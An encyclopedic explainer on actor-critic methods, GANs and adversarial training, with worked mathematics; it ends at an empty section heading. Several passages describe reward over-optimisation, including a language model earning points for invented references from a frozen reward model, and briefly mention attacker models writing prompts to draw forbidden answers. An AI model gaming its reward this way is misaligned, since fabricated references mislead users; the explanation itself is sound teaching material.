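# Actor-critic and adversarial training: when one learned system is trained against another

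## What does it mean to train one learned system against another?

Actor-critic learning and adversarial training are families of machine-learning methods that use two learned components. One component produces something, such as an image, a move in a game or an answer to a question. The other scores or attacks the result, and the outcome guides the first component's training. Examples include generative adversarial networks, many systems that learn by trial and error, and several methods for training language models.

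Engineers use such methods when they cannot write a formula for what they want, such as "looks like a photograph" or "is a useful answer". Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, give the example of a well-designed experimental protocol, which an expert may recognise at a glance but would struggle to capture fully in a scoring rule. So a second network learns the scoring from examples. The learned score contains mistakes, however, and training pushes the first network towards whatever scores well, even where the score is wrong.

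### The basic vocabulary

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It might, for example, use them to calculate the probability that a photograph shows a cat. Training means finding parameters that give a low loss, a single number that is high when the network's outputs are bad. Gradient descent calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, adjusts all the parameters slightly in that direction, and repeats this many thousands of times. People usually picture this as a walker going downhill in fog. The walker's position represents the parameters, the height of the ground represents the loss, and the ground does not move.

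The cat network is trained with labels, which give the right answer whenever it makes a mistake. In reinforcement learning, the learner is a policy, a rule that takes in a situation and picks an action, and it receives only a number, called a reward. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text. Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, stresses that such feedback grades behaviour without showing what the learner should have done instead, so the learner has to try alternatives and compare them. The reward may also come late, as when a chess program loses on move 60 because of a blunder on move 15.

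An evaluator is any component that scores another component's output. Some evaluators are ordinary programs, such as one that multiplies two numbers to check an answer. The harder case is an evaluator that is itself a neural network, with parameters learned from data.

When two components each have their own loss, game theory describes their training better than the idea of minimizing a single loss. A game is zero-sum when one player's gain equals the other's loss. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only its own. In this kind of training, an equilibrium plays the role that a minimum of the loss plays in ordinary training, but an equilibrium may not exist, and gradient descent may not find one even if it does.

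### Opposed, merely accurate, or frozen

In the most familiar arrangement, the two systems have opposed objectives. In a generative adversarial network, the generator turns random numbers into, for example, a picture of a face. The discriminator receives a mixture of real photographs and generated ones and outputs the probability that each is real. Training adjusts the discriminator's parameters to push its output on generated faces towards 0, and the generator's parameters to push that same output towards 1. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2017) compares the pair to a counterfeiter and the police. At the Nash equilibrium, the generated faces follow the same distribution as the real ones, so the discriminator cannot tell them apart and outputs one half for every picture.

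Attacker-defender training of language models has the same structure. One model writes prompts meant to get a forbidden answer from another, which learns to refuse. "Adversarial" describes the losses here and need not mean more. Goodfellow notes that one could equally see the discriminator as a teacher, since it gives the generator the information it needs to improve, though he adds that this cooperative view had not changed the mathematics.

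An actor-critic pair has no such opposition built in. Take a cart on a short track with a pole hinged upright on top. The actor, which is the policy, pushes the cart left or right. The only signal from outside is a failure signal, which comes when the pole tips past a critical angle or the cart hits the end of the track. That is very little to learn from, so a second component, the critic, learns to predict the total reward still to come, which Barto calls the value of the current situation:

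$$V_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward at the next step, and the discount factor $\gamma$ ($0 \le \gamma < 1$) gives distant rewards less weight. With these predictions, a push that lowers the expected future reward gets a negative evaluation immediately, well before the pole drops.

The critic is trained only to reduce its prediction error, so it isn't rewarded when the actor fails. The actor's training, however, favours situations that the critic rates highly, even when the rating is wrong. If the critic overrates positions near the right-hand end of the track, where the cart has seldom been, training will nudge the actor towards them. If the cart then hits the end, the failure signal corrects the critic. But this correction depends on the actor reaching the situations that the critic misjudges. *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks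 and Actor-Critic Methods* (Pfau and Vinyals, 2016) describes how a policy trained on a wrong value function may never explore enough for the critic to learn a right one. This danger applies to methods that train the actor directly on the critic's estimates. Other methods use the critic only to reduce the noise in the actor's updates, and in those even a bad critic introduces no bias.

In the remaining arrangement, the evaluator is frozen. A reward model is a network that learns to score answers, usually from people's choices between pairs of them. Developers then fix its weights and train a language model to score highly. Suppose the people who compared answers tended to prefer those with references, and the reward model learned to add points for anything that looks like a reference. Invented references would then score as well as real ones. The language model never meets a check like the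 end of the cart's track, so the thousandth invented reference earns as many points as the first. Bou and colleagues note that as a policy improves, its outputs can also become unlike the examples on which a fixed reward model was trained. Training past the point where a higher score still means better output is called over-optimisation.

In all of these cases, the component being trained learns about the world only through another component. Pfau and Vinyals point out that only the discriminator, not the generator, has access to real samples, and only the critic, not the actor, has access to the rewards. A generator can learn to draw convincing faces without ever receiving a photograph of one. Similarly, a language model trained against a reward model receives information about human choices only through the reward model's score.

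### Why one loss is not enough

The frozen evaluator is the easiest case to describe mathematically. Its weights are constants, so the policy's loss depends only on the policy's parameters, and gradient descent moves over a fixed loss surface. Gradient descent can minimize this loss well and still produce a bad result, solely because the score no longer measures what it was meant to measure.

When both components learn, each loss depends on both sets of parameters, but each side controls only its own. Goodfellow gives this as the reason for treating the problem as a game rather than as ordinary optimisation. A step that lowers the generator's loss against the current discriminator may raise it against a later one. Minimising the sum of the two losses does not help either, because in a zero-sum game the sum is zero everywhere and so has no gradient to follow.

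When two learned systems train against each other, their losses can level off even though their parameters never settle. In a toy example, each system has a single parameter, $a$ for one and $b$ for the other. The loss for $a$ is $(a-b)^2$, which is lowest when $a=b$, and the loss for $b$ is $(b-a-1)^2$, which is lowest when $b=a+1$. If either parameter is held fixed, gradient descent on the other settles quickly. If both start at zero and learn with equal small steps, the gap between them approaches one half and both losses level off at 0.25, but both parameters keep increasing forever. Someone who watched only the loss curves would think training had finished. There is no Nash equilibrium to reach, because $a=b$ and $b=a+1$ cannot both be true.

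Pfau and Vinyals write generative adversarial networks and actor-critic methods in one common form, as a two-level optimisation problem:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x F(x, y^*(x)), \qquad y^*(x) = \arg\min_y f(x, y)$$

The letters $x$ and $y$ stand for the parameters of the two components, $F$ and $f$ for their losses, and "arg min" for the choice that makes a loss smallest. In the right-hand equation, $y^*(x)$ is the result of training the other component until it can do no better against a given $x$. The left-hand equation then gives the $x$ that does best once the other component has responded in this way. The target moves because the best response $y^*(x)$ changes with $x$.

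Which component goes in the outer optimization problem is partly a matter of convention. Pfau and Vinyals put the evaluator there for both methods. The usual formula for a generative adversarial network puts the generator there, so the discriminator is optimized against a given generator. In a general game, the order can change the solution.

More importantly, the formula assumes that one side is trained to its optimum after every small change in the other, which would be far too slow in practice. As of late 2016, Goodfellow thought the best procedure was to take one gradient step for each player simultaneously, while many other researchers recommended extra steps for one side. Either way, $y$ is usually some distance from $y^*(x)$, still adapted to an earlier $x$. Pfau and Vinyals report that plain gradient descent on such problems often oscillates or collapses to a degenerate solution.

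### Two things called "adversarial training"

The phrase has an older neighbour that causes a good deal of confusion. In research on image classifiers, "adversarial training" usually means training on inputs that a search procedure has altered to cause mistakes. Take a photograph of a road sign. The search looks for the small change to its pixels that most increases the classifier's loss, and the classifier then trains on the altered picture with the correct label. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) includes a limit on how far the altered input may lie from the original. In symbols, with $\theta$ for the classifier's parameters, $s$ for the original picture, $s'$ for the altered one and $L$ for the loss:

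$$\min_\theta \; \max_{s' :\, d(s,s') < \eta} L(\theta, s')$$

The distance $d$ must stay below $\eta$, since otherwise the search could simply replace the road sign with a picture of something else.

This is also a two-level problem, which is why one name came to cover both practices. But the search starts afresh on each picture, with no parameters that carry over, so the attacking side doesn't improve with experience. This makes the mathematics much simpler. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) relies on Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation. It implies that if the search has found the worst change, and the functions are smooth enough, a training step on the altered picture also lowers the worst-case loss. That loss depends only on the classifier's parameters, so training again has a fixed function to minimise. Real networks and searches meet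 the theorem's conditions only approximately, but the loss fell consistently during training in the paper's experiments. The results also depend heavily on the quality of the search. According to the 2022 tutorial, early versions approximated the loss by a straight line, and the resulting networks remained vulnerable to attacks that searched in several steps.

A learned opponent stores what it has already learned in its weights, while a pixel search starts from scratch. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes a defence called iterated adversarial training, in which a network that plays the board game Go trains against adversary networks trained to beat it. The final adversary, from the ninth iteration, had accumulated about 4.1 billion training steps and an estimated 7,337 days' worth of computing on one V100 graphics processor. From here on, "adversarial training" means training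 against a learned opponent.

### Origins, and use in 2026

Barto traces the critic back to a checkers program that Arthur Samuel described in 1959. The modern actor-critic pair comes from a pole-balancing system that Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson published in 1983. The three later described its background and influences in *Looking Back on the Actor-Critic Architecture*. By 1992 Gerald Tesauro had used the architecture for a backgammon program that learned to play at world-class level. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at the Université de Montréal introduced generative adversarial networks in 2014, as a way to generate images without the intractable probability calculations that other methods needed. Two years later Pfau and Vinyals argued that actor-critic methods and generative adversarial networks had close formal parallels, and that each field had accumulated its own techniques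 for keeping training stable.

Language models are now one of the main areas where these methods are tested. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made learned reward models a standard training signal. Because the system being trained can learn to exploit a fixed reward model, developers of recent reasoning models have moved towards rewards from rule-based checks wherever a correct answer exists. Learned critics have also become less common. GRPO, a widely used training method, replaces the learned value function by comparing each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt.

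Learned evaluators are still appealing where no check is available, and several groups now train the evaluator alongside the policy. Bou and colleagues do this with two language models, a generator and a judge. The judge learns to estimate the probability that an answer comes from a set of reference answers rather than from the generator. The generator's reward is that probability, or zero if its output is badly formatted. On arithmetic, code and chemistry tasks, the generator matched one trained on exact correctness checks, provided the judge was capable enough and the training long enough. The runs with a judge were longer than the runs they were compared with.

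After training, people generally use only one of the two systems. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history of the field, explains that generative adversarial networks use the discriminator only during training, and that the generator then produces images on its own.

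## How does a generative adversarial network learn?

At the start of training the generator's weights are random, so its pictures look like television static. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, lay out the training round that gradually turns the static into digits or faces:

1. Feed a batch of random inputs, each written $z$, into the generator $G$ to get a batch of generated pictures $G(z)$, and draw an equally large batch of real photographs.
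2. Run the discriminator $D$ on both batches, and change its weights by a small step that raises its output on the photographs and lowers it on the generated pictures.
3. Generate a fresh batch, run the discriminator on it with its weights fixed, and change the generator's weights by a small step that raises the discriminator's output.

Goodfellow and colleagues ran step 2 once per round, the cheapest option.

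Suppose a generated face has a dark smudge over one eye. In step 3, backpropagation, the standard way to calculate gradients in a neural network, works backwards from the discriminator's output to the picture. For each pixel, it finds whether a lighter value would raise or lower that output. It then continues back through the generator to find which weights darkened those pixels. The generator gets a correction for every pixel, whereas a reinforcement learner would get a single number. But the corrections reflect only what the discriminator has learned. If it has learned only that photographs have a slight grain, the corrections will add grain and leave the smudge in place.

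### The minimax objective

Goodfellow and colleagues write the whole game as one formula:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here $D(x)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that picture $x$ is real, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, taken over real photographs in the first term and generated pictures in the second. The logarithm of a number between 0 and 1 is negative or zero, so $V$ can't exceed 0, and it reaches 0 only if the discriminator is always right and certain. A discriminator that outputs one half for every picture gives $V = \log\tfrac12 + \log\tfrac12 = -\log 4$, or about −1.386 with natural logarithms.

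Training the discriminator raises $V$ and training the generator lowers it, so the game is zero-sum. The generator affects only the second average, because it can't change the photographs.

### The best discriminator for a fixed generator

Hold the generator still and write $p_{\text{gen}}(x)$ for the probability that it produces picture $x$. The part of $V$ that depends on the discriminator's output for this one picture is

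$$p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)\log(1-D(x)).$$

If the discriminator can give any output for any picture, regardless of its outputs for the others, we can maximise this expression separately for each $x$. Setting the derivative with respect to $D(x)$ to zero gives

$$\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{D(x)} = \frac{p_{\text{gen}}(x)}{1-D(x)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_{\text{gen}}(x)}.$$

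This is a maximum, since both logarithms curve downwards. Bayes' rule gives the same value when half of the pictures are real. Nobody can write down the probability of a particular photograph, and the generator cannot output the probability of its own pictures. But a classifier that receives only samples can estimate the ratio between the two, because $D^*/(1-D^*) = p_{\text{data}}/p_{\text{gen}}$.

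Now put $D^*$ back into $V$ to see what the generator faces. Let $m = (p_{\text{data}}+p_{\text{gen}})/2$ be the average of the two distributions. Then $D^* = \tfrac12\, p_{\text{data}}/m$ and $1-D^* = \tfrac12\, p_{\text{gen}}/m$. Each logarithm splits into $-\log 2$ and a ratio, and the value becomes

$$V(D^*,G) = -\log 4 + \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,m) + \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{gen}}\,\|\,m).$$

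KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Half the sum of the two KL terms is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, JSD for short, so

$$V(D^*,G) = -\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}}, p_{\text{gen}}).$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The generator therefore does best against the best discriminator $D^*$ by matching the data distribution exactly, which lowers the value to $-\log 4$. At that point, $D^*$ is one half everywhere.

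### An example with two pictures

Suppose only two pictures exist, a cat and a dog. Each makes up half of the training data, but the generator produces the cat 80% of the time.

| Picture | Share of data | Share of generator's output | Best discriminator output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 / 1.3 ≈ 0.385 |
| Dog | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 / 0.7 ≈ 0.714 |

The dog picture is identical in both sources, but it gets the higher output because a dog is more likely to have come from the data. The value of the game is

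$$0.5\log 0.385 + 0.5\log 0.714 + 0.8\log 0.615 + 0.2\log 0.286 \approx -1.285.$$

This is about 0.101 above the equilibrium value of −1.386, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.051.

Since dogs score better, the generator's next step makes more of them. If it moves to 70% cats and the discriminator then adapts fully, the value falls to about −1.344, which is real progress. But if the discriminator stays as it is in the table while the generator keeps training, the generator does best by producing only dogs. The value then falls to −1.899, far below the equilibrium, which looks like a large improvement for the generator. Once the discriminator adapts, the value rises to −0.955, which is worse for the generator than where it started.

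### What the theorem assumes

Goodfellow and colleagues also prove that training reaches the equilibrium under three strong conditions: both networks have enough capacity, the discriminator reaches its optimum in every round, and each generator update improves the value against that optimal discriminator. They treat the generator as a list of probabilities that training can adjust directly, as in the table above. This makes the problem convex, meaning that any local minimum is also a global minimum, so small steps lead to the lowest value.

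Real training breaks each of these conditions:

- A generator is a finite network, so it can represent only some distributions. Training changes its weights, and the value is not a convex function of the weights.
- One discriminator step per round leaves the discriminator short of its optimum. Goodfellow and colleagues expected that training it fully in each round would cause overfitting on a finite set of photographs.
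- Even the generator's loss differs from the theory, since they recommend a variant that has the same fixed point but stronger gradients early in training.

*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) says that practical training pushes generated pictures across the discriminator's boundary between real and fake, instead of adjusting their probabilities. The paper describes this as a much harder problem, prone to non-convergence and to mode collapse, in which the generator produces a narrower range of pictures.

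The theorem establishes that the game has the right solution, but Goodfellow and colleagues had to rely on experiments to argue that finite networks come near it. The experiments were hard to score because a generator has no formula for the probability of a test picture. They estimated this probability by placing a smooth bump around each generated sample and checking how well the bumps covered the test set. On handwritten digits, their networks scored 225 against 214 for the best of three rivals. On faces, their networks came second, with 2,057 against 2,110. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that the scoring method was noisy and worked poorly for high-dimensional data, and they claimed only that their samples were competitive.

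### The Wasserstein variant

The Jensen–Shannon divergence can be a poor guide when the two distributions don't overlap. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, give an example in which each "picture" is a point on a sheet of paper. The real points lie along a vertical line, and the generated points lie along a parallel line a distance $\theta$ to the right. The generator has one parameter, $\theta$, and should learn to make it zero.

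The best discriminator outputs 1 on the real line and 0 on the generator's line, however close together they are. The divergence is $\log 2$ unless the lines coincide, when it drops to zero. Its slope with respect to $\theta$ is zero whenever the lines are apart, so the generator gets no information about which way to move. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that photographs present a similar problem. They fill only a thin sliver of the space of all possible pixel grids, and a generator's pictures fill another, so the two are unlikely to overlap much.

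To fix this, they measure the earth-mover distance, also known as the Wasserstein-1 distance. If each distribution is pictured as a pile of earth, the distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work means the amount of earth times how far it travels. For the parallel lines this is $|\theta|$, which falls steadily as the lines approach each other. In the cat-and-dog example it would be 0.3 times the distance between the two pictures, because the generator puts 0.3 too much probability on the cat.

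Nobody can calculate the cheapest way to move the earth for a realistic set of photographs. But a classic theorem, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, turns the distance into a maximisation problem that a second network can work on:

$$W(p_{\text{data}},p_{\text{gen}}) = \max_{f}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{gen}}}[f(x)]$$

The function $f$ gives each picture a score, which can be any number. The only restriction, called 1-Lipschitz, is that two pictures' scores can't differ by more than the distance between the pictures. For the parallel lines, the best $f$ is minus the horizontal position. It is 0 on the real line and $-\theta$ on the generated one, and the generator can follow its slope towards the real line from any distance. Arjovsky and colleagues call the network that learns $f$ a critic because it isn't trained to classify, as *Improved Training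 of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) explains. It doesn't predict future reward either, so "scoring network" is a safer name here.

Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the discriminator's probability with an unrestricted score and trained the scoring network for five steps per generator step. To limit the network's slope, they clipped every weight to between −0.01 and 0.01 after each of its steps. They called clipping "a clearly terrible way" to limit the slope, and later versions penalise steep slopes instead.

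"Wasserstein GAN" tested its method on 64-by-64-pixel photographs of bedrooms. With an ordinary generative adversarial network, the estimated divergence often stayed near its maximum of 0.69 even while the pictures improved. With the Wasserstein version, the loss fell as the pictures got better, so researchers could use it to track progress. The method was also less sensitive to the network's design. When a component that normally stabilises the generator was removed, the standard version failed to learn, but the Wasserstein version still produced pictures of bedrooms.

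The loss has an unknown scale that depends on the scoring network, so we can't use it to compare models trained with different scoring networks. A finite network may also miss the best $f$, which leaves the true distance uncertain. Training still became unstable at times with high learning rates or with optimisers that carry momentum from earlier steps.

### Imitating behaviour over time

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) extended the adversarial game to sequences of actions. Unlike an image generator, which finishes in one pass, a robot acts over hundreds of steps, and each action changes the situations it meets next. The paper's learner has recordings of an expert but no reward function, and it can't ask the expert for more demonstrations.

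The simplest approach, behavioural cloning, treats the recordings as labelled examples of what to do in each situation. Its errors compound. If a cloned driving policy drifts slightly towards the kerb, it reaches positions where the expert never drove, so it has no examples of how to steer back.

Ho and Ermon compare something broader, the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy $\pi$ ends up in each situation $s$ and takes each action $a$ there:

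$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

The sum gives the discounted frequency of the situation, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of the action in that situation. The discriminator receives pairs of situations and actions and learns to tell the expert's from the learner's. If the learner spends time near the kerb, the discriminator can detect those pairs even when each steering action looks reasonable.

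The image method would now send a gradient back through the discriminator into the generator. That doesn't work here, because the consequences of an action pass through an environment whose equations the method doesn't know. As *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) puts it, the policy instead gets a reward for confusing the discriminator. With $D$ as the probability that a pair came from the expert, that reward is

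$$r(s,a) = -\log(1-D(s,a)).$$

(Ho and Ermon reverse the two class labels and minimise a cost, which is equivalent.) In each round, they run the policy in a simulator, update the discriminator on the new recordings, and then update the policy by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning counts later rewards too, so the policy can learn to turn the wheel now to be in the middle of the lane later. Ho and Ermon also limit how much the policy can change in one update. The earlier derivation still applies, with occupancy measures in place of picture probabilities, so against the best discriminator the policy minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its occupancy measure and the expert's.

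They tried this on nine simulated control tasks, using experts trained on the true rewards. On the harder physics tasks, the imitators almost always reached at least 70% of expert performance. On a simulated humanoid, they matched the expert with every dataset size tested, while behavioural cloning never got beyond 60%. Behavioural cloning needed less expert data on one task, Reacher. Although the adversarial method reduces the need for demonstrations, it took about as much practice in the simulator as training the expert from the true reward.

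When imitation succeeds completely, the discriminator outputs one half for every pair, so every action earns the same learned reward, $\log 2$, and the reward no longer distinguishes good driving from bad. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* likewise cautions that such rewards may not correspond to a true reward. Because the reward is positive for every pair, it also favors policies that last longer in tasks that can end early. A policy that lasts 1,000 steps with $D=0.1$ collects about 105 in total, while one that lasts 100 steps with $D=0.5$ collects about 69, even though the second resembles the expert more.

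### Image and video generation in 2025 and 2026

Mao, Wang and colleagues write in *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) that diffusion models have replaced generative adversarial networks as the dominant method of image generation. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and it generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing the noise step by step. Its training is ordinary regression with no opponent, and Mao and colleagues credit this training with stability and better coverage of the variety in the data. Diffusion models are slower, however, because the original version needed 1,000 passes through the network for one picture and better sampling methods still need tens, while a generative adversarial network needs one.

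Developers now often use a discriminator to close that gap. In a process called distillation, they train a fast "student" to do in one or a few steps what a slow diffusion model does in many. *Uncertainty-Aware Consistency Distillation for Few-Step Video Generation* (2026) reports that matching the slow model by regression alone tends to give blurry results. If the same noisy input could become either of two sharp pictures, the student minimizes its squared error by producing their average, which is blurry. A discriminator can easily learn to tell such averages from real photographs, so adding it to the loss pushes the student towards one of the sharp pictures.

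The technique has moved quickly from images to video. *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (2025) describes turning a text-to-video diffusion model into a one-step generator by training it further with a discriminator and real data. *Autoregressive Adversarial Post-Training for Real-Time Interactive Video Generation* (2025) extends this to video that a user can steer while it plays. During training, the generator builds each frame on its own earlier frames, as it will in use, and the discriminator scores all the frames in one pass. Building on its own frames exposes the generator to its accumulated mistakes, the same kind of mistakes that can make a driving system trained by behavioural cloning drift towards the kerb.

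A discriminator also helps train the compressors that many of these generators rely on. A video is too large to generate pixel by pixel, so one network compresses it into a code and another reconstructs the video from that code. Most of the training loss measures how closely the reconstruction matches the original, and a smaller adversarial term restores sharpness. *AVTok* (2026), which compresses sound and video together, gives the video's adversarial term a weight of 0.3 and pixel accuracy a weight of 1.0. *VideoRAE* (2026) keeps an adversarial loss specifically for fine texture.

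Many recent discriminators start from a pretrained network. The one in *TrackTok* (2026), another video compressor, is a frozen, pretrained vision network with a small classifier on top that is trained alongside the generator. The classifier can adapt as the generator changes, but it can't learn to tell a real video from a generated one if the frozen network produces the same output for both.

An adversarial loss rewards a picture for looking real, even if it is inaccurate. *OmniVR* (2026), which restores archival film, uses a discriminator that examines short runs of consecutive frames, so it can judge motion as well as single images. According to the paper, the adversarial loss shifts the optimum, so the one-step restorer only approximates the restoration process it was meant to learn. A crisp face in a restored crowd scene may therefore be based partly on what faces usually look like,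 and not only on the film.

Some researchers still train generators mainly or entirely by the adversarial game. They usually compare results by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far generated pictures differ from real ones in the features that a trained classifier extracts. Lower is better, though FID is itself a frozen learned evaluator and can miss whatever its classifier ignores. On a standard set of faces, Huang and colleagues reached 2.75 with a simplified, modernised design, compared with 3.78 for the older StyleGAN2. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 categories of photographs, *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2025) reports 2.18, generating each picture in a single step. *Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.94 with a 112-layer network and an added loss that encourages the generator to map each noise input to a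 definite picture.

The same group also used a discriminator to improve existing models. In *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (2026), Lin, Yang and colleagues took a close relative of a diffusion model, trained with squared error, and trained it further against a discriminator. Its ImageNet FID fell from 8.26 to 3.63. With guidance, a common technique that steers samples more strongly towards the requested category, the improvement was much smaller, from 2.06 to 1.53. This suggests that developers could already get part of the discriminator's benefit in other ways. The best one-step FID among these results, 1.29 on the same benchmark, comes from a non-adversarial method in *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026).

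## Is an actor-critic pair a contest?

An actor and a critic don't have opposed losses, but many actors still exploit their critics' errors, because a search for actions with high estimates also finds actions whose estimates are too high. The harm this does depends largely on how the actor uses the critic.

### One step of learning

Take the cart and pole again, with a reward of −1 for a failure and 0 at every other moment. The critic's value function $V(s)$ gives its estimate for each situation $s$, and an estimate near −1 means that failure is close. *From Classical to Quantum Reinforcement Learning and Its Applications in Quantum Control* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which one number trains both networks. With a discount factor of 0.9, a single step might go like this:

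1. The pole leans slightly to the right, and the critic's estimate is $V(s) = -0.2$. The actor pushes the cart left, which is the wrong way.
2. The pole leans further. The reward is 0, since the pole is still up, and the critic's estimate for the new situation is $V(s') = -0.5$.
3. The temporal-difference error (TD error) measures how much better or worse things look than the critic predicted: $\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s) = 0 + 0.9 \times (-0.5) - (-0.2) = -0.25$.
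4. The critic's parameters $w$ change by $\beta\,\delta\,\nabla_w V(s)$, where $\beta$ is a small learning rate. This lowers $V(s)$ a little, from −0.2 towards −0.45.
5. The actor's parameters $\theta$ change by $\alpha\,\delta\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, where $\alpha$ is another small learning rate. The gradient points towards making the left push more likely, so a negative $\delta$ makes it less likely.

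The target of −0.45 in step 4 comes entirely from the critic's own estimate of the next state's value, −0.5. This method, called bootstrapping, lets the critic learn at every step instead of waiting for the pole to fall. But if the estimate is wrong, the target for $V(s)$ contains nine-tenths of the error.

### A critic that only reduces noise

The safest way to use a critic is as a baseline. The actor waits for the actual return $R$, which is the discounted reward that really followed the action, and subtracts the critic's estimate $b(s)$ for the situation. Each action then contributes

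$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\bigl(R - b(s)\bigr)$$

to the update. The baseline has no effect on the average update, because the probabilities of the actions always add up to 1:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b(s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Suppose the policy picks left or right with equal probability, and left returns 10 while right returns 12. Raising the policy's single parameter makes right more likely. The gradient of the log-probability is then −0.5 for left and +0.5 for right.

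| Baseline | Update after going left | Update after going right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no critic) | −5 | +6 | +0.5 |
| 11 (accurate critic) | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 100 (terrible critic) | +45 | −44 | +0.5 |

Every sample moves the policy the right way with the accurate critic. Individual updates vary wildly with the terrible one, so learning would take far more samples, but the average update is still correct. The actor can't exploit this critic's mistakes, because overrating a situation doesn't favour any particular action in it.

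This guarantee holds only if the baseline doesn't depend on the action and $R$ is the real return. The five-step procedure above breaks the second condition because it uses $V(s')$ in place of the rewards that haven't arrived yet. If the critic overestimates the value of the right-hand end of the track, a push in that direction produces a positive TD error when it shouldn't.

Many methods therefore settle for a compromise called generalized advantage estimation. As de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning Without Critics?*, it adds up the TD errors of the following steps with shrinking weights:

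$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The advantage $\hat A_t$ estimates how much better the action was than the policy's average in that situation. With $\lambda = 0$, it is the one-step TD error. With $\lambda = 1$, the critic's later estimates cancel out, and over a complete episode $\hat A_t$ equals the real return minus $V(s_t)$, so the guarantee holds again. Between these values, raising $\lambda$ increases noise and reduces the bias from the critic.

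### A critic whose slope the actor climbs

Robots usually need continuous actions, such as a force of 3.7 newtons. For these, many methods train a critic $Q(s,a)$ that scores a situation and an action together, and an actor $\pi_\phi(s)$ that outputs the force directly. The actor's update is

$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}_s\Bigl[\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\pi_\phi(s)}\;\nabla_\phi \pi_\phi(s)\Bigr].$$

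The first factor shows whether slightly more force would raise the critic's estimate, and the second shows how to change the actor's parameters to produce more force. A generator gets its pixel corrections from a discriminator in the same way.

The real return doesn't appear in this formula, so the actor's update is the same whether a peak in the critic's estimate is true or false. If the critic has a false peak at 8 newtons, an actor on its slope will climb it.

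### A generative adversarial network as an actor-critic pair

Pfau and Vinyals show how close the two methods are by describing an environment in which an actor-critic pair becomes a generative adversarial network. In a single action, the actor sets every pixel of a picture. The environment then randomly shows either that picture or a real photograph, and the reward is 1 for a photograph and 0 for the actor's picture. The critic receives the picture shown and learns to predict the reward, which makes it a discriminator. The environment is stateless, so no picture affects what happens later.

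To make the match exact, they need some adjustments:

- The actor must be blind. If it had access to the photograph, it could simply copy it.
- The critic must use the discriminator's classification loss instead of squared prediction error, and the gradients that reach the actor need a matching change of scale.
- The actor must not update when the environment shows a photograph, since its own picture played no part in that result.

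The actor can't affect the reward in this environment. A random choice with even odds decides it, so the true value of every policy is 0.5 and the true policy gradient is always zero. Pfau and Vinyals use this to explain why the actor and critic oppose each other. Suppose photographs have a slight grain and the actor's pictures don't. The critic learns from its examples that grain is correlated with reward, but those examples can't show that adding grain doesn't cause reward. So the actor adds grain and the critic's estimate rises, while the real reward still arrives half the time. The critic then learns that grain no longer predicts reward and lowers its estimate. Any increase the actor produces in the estimate is therefore an error, which the critic's training corrects.

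On an ordinary task, part of the rise in the critic's estimate reflects better performance by the actor. If the actor learns to push right when the pole leans right, the estimate rises and the pole stays up longer, so later critic updates don't need to lower the estimate. Pfau and Vinyals say that the two updates should ideally be orthogonal, so that neither undoes the other. An actor-critic pair is therefore a contest only to the extent that the actor's gains come from the critic's errors, and that share can change during training.

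The critic's task is harder than the discriminator's in one respect, though, because a bootstrapping critic learns from targets that contain its own mistakes. The discriminator's labels are always right, since the training program records which pictures came from the generator.

### Why the chosen action looks better than it is

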